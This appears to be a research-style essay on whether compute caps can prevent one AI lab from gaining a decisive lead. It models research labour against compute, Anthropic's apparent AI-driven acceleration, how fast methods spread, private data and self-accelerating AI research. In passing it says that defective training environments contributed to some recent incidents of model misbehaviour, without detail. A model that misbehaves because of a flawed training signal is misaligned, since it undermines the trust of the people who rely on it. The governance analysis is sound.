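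The compute needed to find better algorithms depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. The researcher Tom Davidson argues that they can learn a lot from these, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can do fewer training runs at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This suggests that university researchers, who can't afford such experiments, are at a disadvantage. It gives less reason to expect differences between labs that all have hundreds of thousands of chips.

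DeepSeek's record suggests that finding better algorithms takes far less compute than the largest training runs use. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. But according to Josephson, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. He expects export controls to slow such discoveries without stopping them, while Barnett expects a weaker effect. Neither study measured how much more a lab discovers when it has more compute.

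### Combining researchers and compute

A production function gives a rough answer. Tadepalli uses one from Ryan Greenblatt, who published it with Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labour, from people or AI, and R is R&D compute. Doubling L alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling R alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The exponents are assumptions about a lab's research and weren't measured from past discoveries.

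Suppose two labs have equally good researchers, neither learns from the other, and one has twice the R&D compute. If the larger lab's efficiency grows sixfold in a year, the smaller lab's grows about 3.7-fold. The larger lab then has a private multiplier of 1.6, worth about 3 index points with k at 6.5, in addition to the 4.5 points from having twice the training compute. In this model, an actor's compute share affects its methods, but a smaller lab can compensate with more research labour. A lab with a tenth of its rival's R&D compute needs 6.6 times as much labour to progress at the same speed.

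The possibility of compensating comes from the form of the equation, which lets labour replace compute without limit. A more general version drops that assumption:

rate ∝ (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the original equation. As ρ becomes more negative, the scarcer input matters more, until the rate depends only on whichever of L and R is smaller relative to its starting level. The table gives the speed of progress, with the starting speed set at 1.

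| Change in inputs | Original equation | ρ = −1 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| A hundred times the labour | 12.6 | 2.2 | 1 |
| A tenth of the compute | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ten times the labour, a tenth of the compute | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Ten times as much of both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The fourth row matters most for a cap. With the original equation, an actor that has ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute makes slightly faster progress than its rival. With ρ at −1, it makes progress about a fifth as fast, and adding researchers could never bring it to half its rival's speed. Whether talent or AI labour can make up for missing chips therefore depends largely on ρ, and researchers have no reliable estimate of ρ.

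Whitfill and colleagues link algorithmic progress more closely to compute. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so the time horizon of AI agents grows in proportion to compute, and software progress can't keep accelerating on its own. They derived this relationship from the steady growth of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025, when AI did little of the research. Progress at Anthropic since then is a harder test of the model, because AI now does much more of the research.

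### Anthropic's acceleration

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

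Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers.

METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because the reasons for it are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible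 that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if only methods sped up, they must have improved more than twice as fast as before. If methods normally supply a fraction s of the growth in effective compute, the required speed-up x satisfies

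2 = s × x + (1 − s)

If s is a half, x is 3, and if s is two-thirds, x is 2.5. Labour is only one input to better methods. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so she squares the speed-up to get the labour multiplier. Allowing for some uncertainty in x, she gets a multiplier of 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12.

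Outside estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up in engineering at a factor of 1.6 and the resulting speed-up in AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is part of research labour, not all of it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) directly tested the effect of a better model. Participants had eight working hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows that changing the model can greatly increase how much a researcher gets done, but the pilot used one well-defined task and had no group without AI, so it can't confirm a tenfold multiplier.

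Cotra's multiplier also depends on the assumption that Anthropic's R&D compute grew no faster than before. With the exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, making methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes five to seven times the labour if compute keeps growing at its earlier rate. If R&D compute rises in proportion to labour, both need to increase only 2.5- to 3-fold.

### How much of the speed-up came from R&D compute

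Tadepalli argues that R&D compute did rise with labour, and that METR's 80% credits AI with part of its effect. Suppose AI makes each researcher u times as productive. There are then more ideas to test, which makes compute more valuable. In the production function, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (uL/R)^0.55. If chips cost the same as before and each unit of progress is worth the same, Anthropic should keep adding them until R has also grown u-fold. Progress then speeds up by

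u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

METR's public findings don't rule this out. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that METR excluded growth in training compute as the explanation but didn't mention growth in R&D compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR expects no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding compute. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in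 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The argument's weakest assumption, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is that each additional chip costs the same. Anthropic has to buy or rent it in a tight market or take it away from paying customers. Suppose the cost of one more chip rises as R^η. The lab then raises R only by u^(0.55/(0.55 + η)), and AI's share of what the two inputs contribute together is

1 / (1 + 0.45/(0.55 + η))

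| Rise in the cost of one more chip when R&D compute doubles | AI's share of the joint contribution | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli stresses the last row, where AI's share of the joint contribution reaches about 80%. That requires the cost to rise 2.5-fold with every doubling, which seems extreme. But his headline claim, that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, no longer holds once the cost rises by more than about 15%. A rise of 15% would be unsurprising, since Anthropic was short enough of chips in the spring of 2026 to rent a rival's entire data centre. If labour and compute can't easily replace each other, compute's share is larger, and AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

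Anthropic might also have moved too slowly to reach the ideal amount of compute. AI would account for 80% of the joint contribution only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment in a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, since allocating compute is one of a frontier lab's main decisions. He also rejects the idea that labour should have a much larger exponent, such as 0.9, because labs spend more on R&D compute than on staff.

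Public spending figures are consistent with his account but don't establish it. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to just under $10 billion in 2026's third quarter, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Steady fourfold annual growth would not explain an acceleration, because compute for research was already growing at that rate before October 2025. The third-quarter figure exceeds the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of the year, which suggests that growth has sped up, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. But much of the increase came well after the acceleration began.

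A history of Anthropic's R&D compute by quarter would show whether Tadepalli is right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for labs to publish, but it gives only a single snapshot of the company's own allocation, which can't show how the amount changed.

Part of the dispute is about how to assign credit. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the benefits of extra compute, since the compute was worth adding only because AI had supplied more ideas to test. To judge the effect of a compute cap, it matters more what would have happened without the extra chips. If AI triples research labour and compute also triples, progress becomes three times as fast. If a cap holds R&D compute fixed, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast with the original equation and 1.6 times as fast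 with ρ at −1. Even an acceleration that AI started could therefore depend heavily on compute.

### Can AI make experiments go further?

AI could also reduce the compute research needs by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended research problems. The model being tested designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model interprets the results and designs the next one. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill don't affect the result. Each attempt ends after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of elapsed time.

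The score is a compute multiplier relative to the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. A model that reaches the same result with half as much experimental compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

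Their final results have improved much more slowly and at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months. Both findings can be true if experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 84 after 40 hours of compute, having reached 80 after 20. A model that reaches 84 in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, but its final score might be only 86. The faster trend therefore measures how much compute a model saves in matching experts' results, and is weaker evidence of its chances of finding something better.

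In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 on R&D compute makes software progress about 1.45 times as fast. The multiplier doesn't narrow the gap between two labs that use the same model, because both get it. A lab gains on its rivals only if it uses a better research model that it doesn't share with them.

Each TasteVal attempt also uses little compute. Its 40 H100-hours, at 40% of peak throughput, come to about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than the experiments in the Transformer paper used. The benchmark therefore can't test how well models predict which methods will work in runs a million times larger, where compute-dependent advances produce their gains. It also doesn't test the choice of research problem.

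Models seem weaker at that choice, at least in safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two research proposals was better and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated agreement rate for other human researchers is 77%. Judging safety proposals is different from judging ideas for more efficient training, where an experiment can eventually show who was right.

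### Google DeepMind's differing accounts

Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so a similar acceleration there would be evidence that compute and AI labour together are enough to produce one. DeepMind's statements about its own progress conflict. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

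The following month, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer work than the October figures covered, or speaking less precisely. The October account deserves more weight for the period it covers because it includes measurements.

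It also fits the production function. Code is only one part of research labour, so a lab can automate most of its coding and still be limited by ideas, judgement or compute for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* offers another explanation for DeepMind's slower research: its models were worse than rivals' at coding and machine-learning research, and its staff probably used them less. If so, DeepMind's larger stock of compute didn't make its research faster than Anthropic's because Anthropic had better models to do the research.

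## How long can a lab lead its equals through methods, data or talent?

If a cap gave every leading lab the same compute, the compute term would drop out of the formula for one lab's lead, leaving only the private multiplier:

lead = k × ln(A₁/A₂)

The five American labs have fairly close to equal compute. At the end of 2025, four were within a factor of two of each other, and SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's total. Their record since 2024 gives a rough idea of how large a private multiplier gets and how soon rivals catch up.

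### How fast reasoning training spread

Reasoning training is the best-documented case of one lab finding a valuable method before the others. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. The table shows when each rival first released a higher-scoring model, based on the index scores Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| Lab | First model above o1-preview (135.8) | Delay | First model above o1 (142.7) | Delay |
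|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 4 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 9 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 months | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 3, April 2025 | 7 months | Grok 4, July 2025 | 7 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 19 months | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 16 months |

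OpenAI's lead was largest just after the release of o1, when the best rival model was 7.5 points behind. At equal compute, that gap implies a private multiplier of 3.2 if k is 6.5, or 6.5 if k is 4. Five weeks later R1 cut the gap to 3 points, and five weeks after that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to less than 1.

The method spread so fast partly because it turned out to be simple. Before R1, outsiders wondered whether o1 used a more elaborate method, such as searching through branching lines of reasoning or having a second model grade each step. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* concluded from R1 that o1 might have used plain "guess & check". A method that needed many tricks to work together would presumably have taken longer to copy.

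Even though it lost that advantage, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. It held a series of small leads, usually under 4 points. Some of this came from compute, since OpenAI had the most of the five labs and several of its top scorers were "Pro" versions, which use extra inference-time compute. The data also leave out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Still, a lab can evidently stay ahead for much longer than it can keep any one secret.

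### Two speed-ups a year apart

Anthropic had a reasoning model five months after o1-preview, yet its progress did not speed up for good until late 2025. In November 2026, nostalgebraist attributed the delay to late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, arguing from each lab's separate trend. When the industry's frontier seemed to accelerate in 2024, only OpenAI's models, which were the frontier at the time, had sped up. Before either lab sped up, Anthropic's models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's, so a similar speed-up later let Anthropic catch up and become the frontier. The frontier did not reach four times its pre-2024 pace, as it should have if AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time.

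Epoch AI's scores mostly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By then, Anthropic had caught up with the industry trend but was not clearly ahead of it. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and the trend since September 2024 predicted 162.0 for that date.

The rival explanation is that AI now does much of Anthropic's research. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. But AI may have helped too little early on to explain the start of the acceleration. In an internal survey in February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher said that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. Todd doubts even that figure in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because software engineers in an earlier study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The lower outside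 estimates are that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2 that spring, and models from late 2025 must have helped less.

Todd thought two other explanations for Mythos Preview's high scores were more likely. Anthropic had been behind and may have caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large. Under the logarithmic rule, five times the training compute adds 6 to 10 points. Mythos seemed to deliver about six months of progress on agentic work in two months. At the frontier's usual pace, six months of progress is 7 points, so size alone could account for the jump.

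dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combined the explanations. He refitted METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also matches the data well. With so few models, several stories fit.

One later score is some evidence of a second speed-up. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gives Fable 5.2 a score of 173. Anthropic released the model around the start of November, when the industry trend predicted about 168, and 173 is near the top of the 90% range around that prediction. This is only one model, but if others also score this far above the trend, nostalgebraist's claim that each lab had only one speed-up will no longer hold. Late adoption explains the timing of Anthropic's acceleration in 2025 better than AI assistance does, but it explains the company's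 progress since the summer of 2026 less well.

### Does Anthropic train more efficiently than its rivals?

Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but he gave no figure. This is the only public claim of a private multiplier by a leading lab's own staff in this period. He made it while arguing for a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's models, and IT之家 reports that he accepted a competitive disadvantage in disclosing the company's compute. Both facts make the claim more credible, but Anthropic also benefits from looking efficient to investors and recruits.

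A rough check is possible with Epoch AI's data. Dividing the multiplier implied by a gap in scores by the ratio of compute leaves the part that compute doesn't explain:

A₁/A₂ = e^((I₁ − I₂)/k) ÷ (C₁/C₂)

The table compares Anthropic's best score by mid-August 2026 (162.5) with each rival's. It uses total compute at the end of 2025 as a stand-in for training compute.

| Rival | Best score | Compute relative to Anthropic's | Anthropic's multiplier, k = 6.5 | Anthropic's multiplier, k = 4 |
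|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 156.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

All eight multipliers are above 1, as McCandlish's claim predicts, but they are sensitive to small errors in the scores. A 3-point error in one score changes a multiplier by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, enough to erase Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI. Google's multiplier partly reflects timing, since its best model in August was a small, fast one and its last large release was in February.

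The same calculation for September 2025 gives OpenAI a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.5 over Anthropic. If both results are right, the order of the two labs reversed in less than a year.

A proper test needs the training compute of comparable models from at least two labs, which outsiders don't have. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of reasoning training as an equivalent gain in compute, but it had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. The labs' published loss curves can't be compared with each other because each lab measures loss on its own data.

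Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. If the same evaluators had similar access at a second lab, they could publish the ratio of the two labs' efficiency without revealing either lab's figures.

There is some reason to doubt that secret model designs could give a lab a very large multiplier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself, better architectures and training algorithms have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Spread over seven years, that is less than 1.4-fold a year, so a one-year lead in this area would give a lab a multiplier below 1.4. Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods from 2026 tripled Anthropic's pretraining efficiency, which is well above that rate. If he is right, either 2026 was exceptional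 or much of the gain came from something else, such as data.

### Data that rivals can't get

Exclusive data lets a lab get more capability from the same compute if its models learn more per FLOP from that data than from public text. Labs can license or commission such data. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on both proprietary and public data, but the company did not disclose the amount or contents.

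A lab also gets training data from its customers. When a programmer uses a coding agent, the record includes a real task, the model's attempt, and often whether the programmer kept the result. The lab can turn such records into training problems with a built-in measure of success. A lab with more users gets more of these records, which its rivals can't download.

Users may object to a lab training on their work. In *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the user anaguma reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and a collaborator had spent a year on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. They worked partly with OpenAI's Codex and put all their drafts into it. OpenAI researchers then told Buckmaster that an internal model had produced a proof, and he asked whether it had trained on those sessions. His question isn't evidence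 that it had, but experts' unpublished drafts could be worth far more as training data than their volume suggests.

Training environments for reinforcement learning are the third kind of data. Each simulates a workplace tool, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, and includes tasks and an automatic way to score them. Anthropic has thousands, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Quality matters too, since Anthropic has evidence that defective environments contributed to some recent incidents of misbehaviour. Environments are less exclusive than user records because labs can buy them, and one supplier can serve several labs. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them.

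Nobody has published a measurement of what exclusive data is worth to a lab, but Patel and Han's experiments with public data allow a rough estimate. Six years of improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, or about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a lab whose data was two years ahead of a rival's would train about 2.3 times as efficiently. The experiments used tiny models and no reinforcement learning, so the figure could be well off for a frontier lab.

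The gains from environments also seem to be confined to the skills they teach. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setting labs had not focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. Still, a lab with the best environments for one kind of work may have a large multiplier for that work but no multiplier for other kinds.

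### What Meta's money and SpaceXAI's chips bought

Meta tried to return to the frontier by spending heavily on talent. In July 2024, its Llama 3.1 405B was only a point behind the best model on Epoch AI's index. By April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it was 11.6 points behind. That June, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. Several of the recruits had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

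The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out about nine months later. It scored 152.6, which was 6 points below the frontier, so Meta had closed about half the gap in a year. That is equivalent to a 2.4-fold to 4-fold gain in effective compute relative to the leaders, though some of the gain may have come from more chips. Meta then stopped gaining on the leaders, and in August 2026 Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points behind.

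Meta's recruits brought what they knew in mid-2025, but the leaders had improved on it by the time Meta could train and release a model. Hiring therefore seems to work much like other ways of catching up, and Meta's case is no evidence that money alone can buy a lead. It also can't show what Meta would have achieved without the recruits.

SpaceXAI is the opposite case, a lab whose main strength was getting chips running quickly. In 2024 it built its first large data centre, Colossus, in about four months. A year later it came within a point of the frontier with Grok 4, by training it with an estimated eight times the compute of GPT-5. But Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind in July 2026, and Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points behind in August.

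By then SpaceXAI was renting chips to its rivals. It had a deal with Anthropic, and the newsletter *AI #172* mentions another with Google. This suggests that SpaceXAI's own researchers could not make the best use of the chips, although the company may simply have valued the rent more because it had other projects to fund.

Neither SpaceXAI nor Meta was hopelessly behind per unit of compute. In the August comparison, SpaceXAI trailed Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5 after adjusting for its smaller fleet. SpaceXAI used its chips to draw level briefly, while Meta narrowed its deficit by recruiting.

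### The size and life of a private multiplier

These cases suggest that the best lab's multiplier over another leading lab is usually between 1.5 and 5, with the closest rivals at the low end and labs with a weaker team or a late start at the high end. Mertens and colleagues measured developer effects that differ by less than a factor of three among the same five labs, which fits this range. The apparent 12-fold gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 falls outside it, but that figure depends on two speculative compute estimates.

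If the labs had equal compute, the multipliers in the August table would put Anthropic about 2 points ahead of its closest rival and about 7 points ahead of its most distant one. At 14 points a year, those leads amount to two months and six months.

A single method seems to stay private for three to seven months when rivals can see the product and have the staff to copy it. If nostalgebraist is right, getting the full benefit of a known method can take another six months or more. Meta took 16 months to match o1, and did so only after largely rebuilding its team.

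### Staff moves, secrecy and AI researchers

People carry methods between labs when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and another group founded Thinking Machines in early 2025. In July 2026, Thinking Machines released a model that scored 150.2, the level GPT-5 had reached eleven months earlier. Some Chinese open-weight models had already reached that level, so inside knowledge wasn't essential. California, where most of these labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, though trade-secret law applies to what they take with them.

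How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each of them has a 10% chance per year of joining a rival. The chance that none of N people has done so after t years is then 0.9^(N × t). Suppose also that the rival needs three months to train a model with the method, that efficiency at the leading lab grows sixfold a year, and that half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, stays private until someone leaves.

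| People who know | Typical time until one joins a rival | Time until the rival has a model | Private multiplier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 months | 7 months | 1.7 |
| 5 | 16 months | 19 months | 4.1 |
| 2 | 39 months | 42 months | 24 |

The first row is close to what happened with reasoning training. The last row is probably too high, because it assumes that no rival makes the same discovery for three and a half years. The inputs are invented, but they show how sensitive the multiplier is to secrecy.

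Research by AI could move a lab down this table. If copies of a model find a better training method, only a few employees might need to understand it, so fewer people could take it to a rival. If the lab sells the model, rivals get its general skill but not its record of the lab's experiments. If the lab also keeps its best models internal, rivals lose the hint that a new method exists. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index, a difference about as large as the gap between leading labs. But OpenAI also had an unreleased model that month, according to 机器之心, so the difference doesn't measure Anthropic's lead.

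Secrets could still be stolen, and rivals' AI researchers may find the same methods independently. How often they would do so is unknown, but frequent rediscovery would keep multipliers near their present size even under strict secrecy.

A government could instead require labs to share their methods. Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement discussed by backslashN, would make algorithmic progress public and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. That would remove most of the advantage labs get from private methods, but not the advantage they get from private data. backslashN worries that frontier training now takes so little compute that unmonitored clusters could use the published methods too.

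## Could one actor pull decisively ahead under a binding compute cap?

A compute cap can take away a leader's extra chips, but the leader keeps its methods, data and staff. The size of the lead these could give it depends on what the cap limits. This section assumes governments fully enforce the cap, so nobody hides chips or rents more through a front company.

### Capping training runs and capping shares

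Some proposals limit the size of a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban runs above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals limit an actor's share of all compute, which has very different effects.

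Suppose five actors have a million H100-equivalents between them, with 600,000 belonging to the leader and 100,000 to each rival. At 40% of peak speed, the leader can finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 70 minutes, and a rival can finish one in about seven hours. A cap at that size therefore equalises the compute behind their biggest models. But the leader still has six times as much compute as each rival for experiments and for running AI models that do research. If each copy of such a model has 100 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second, and the chips running it reach 10% of peak speed, one H100 can run about ten copies. With a third of their chips given to this work, the leader can run 2 million copies and each rival can run 330,000.

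A cap of 20% on each actor's share limits all of these uses. With only five actors, it also forces an equal split. If the rivals take over the leader's surplus chips, each actor has 200,000 chips, enough to run 670,000 AI researchers. If the surplus sits idle, the leader must drop to 100,000, because anything more would exceed a fifth of the chips still in use.

A cap on an actor's share of compute still lets its compute grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the compute of an actor with a constant share would grow just as fast. Only a limit fixed in chips or FLOP would keep an actor's compute constant.

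Governments could also restrict what companies do with their chips. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to temporarily pause improvements to frontier models by making companies use all their compute for inference. The rule would have to specify inference for outside customers, because running AI systems that do research is also inference.

### Five actors, with and without a cap

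Before the cap, the leader has six times each rival's compute. If everyone's methods are equally good, the logarithmic rule gives the leader an advantage of 6.5 × ln 6, or about 12 ECI points (7 if k is 4 instead of 6.5). A 20% cap on share reduces this advantage to zero. To regain it, the leader needs a private multiplier of 6. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6× a year, the leader's methods must be a year ahead of everyone else's. The leading labs' recent private multipliers over one another have mostly been between 1.5 and 5, and rivals have usually copied a new method within three to seven months.

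The cap also slows the leader's research. If its R&D compute falls in proportion to its total compute, the production function used earlier implies that a drop from a 60% share to 20% slows its progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.6, so its methods improve about 3× a year instead of 6×. Its rivals' compute doubles. If their research labour equals the leader's, their progress rises from 2.2× a year to 3×, and nobody pulls ahead.

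A cap on run size alone would not change the difference in research speed. The leader's methods would improve 6× a year and each rival's 2.2×. If neither side learned from the other, the leader's private multiplier would be 2.7 after one year and 7 after two years. By then its lead would be slightly larger than the one the cap had removed.

In practice, rivals learn from the leader, and how soon they learn determines how large a lead can get. Suppose each of the leader's methods reaches its rivals after a fixed delay, and the rivals discover no methods before the leader does. With k at 6.5, the earlier formula for the value of a head start then gives the following leads in ECI points.

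| Delay before rivals have a method | 20% cap, methods improve 3× a year | 20% cap, methods improve 6× a year | No cap, methods improve 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 12 months | 7 | 12 | 23 |
| 24 months | 14 | 23 | 35 |

With a five-month delay, which is typical of recent experience, the cap shrinks the lead from 16 points to between 3 and 5. If the leader could keep its methods secret for two years, its lead under the cap would be larger than the one its compute alone gave it before.

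A capped leader could also do more research than its rivals with the same chips. If the rivals' methods improve 3× a year, the leader would need about six times their research labour to gain a private multiplier of 6 within a year, assuming labour can readily replace compute. If labour can't, and ρ is −1 in the more general production function, even unlimited labour would give the leader a multiplier of only 3.8 in the first year.

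### Progress that feeds on itself

Six times as much labour would be hard to get by hiring people. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a lab with more efficient models gets more research from the same chips, which it can use to make its models even more efficient. Researchers call this process a software intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating without additional compute.

Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets the lab run twice as many AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The lab now supplies effort twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

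2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

| Returns to research, r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.07 | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.1 years |

When r is above 1, a small head start can turn into a large private multiplier. If r is 2 and a rival with the same compute starts the process three months after the leader, the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the rival's after seven months and eight times as efficient after twelve. At k = 6.5, that eightfold advantage is equivalent to 14 ECI points, although the rival is still only three months behind. If r were 1, a three-month lead would always make the leader's methods 1.7 times as efficient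 as the rival's.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. Based on past data, they assume that algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort. One natural-log unit of efficiency adds 6.5 ECI points, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above the model that Anthropic offered when it launched its coding agent. Even if the staff weren't exaggerating, the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the required 15%.

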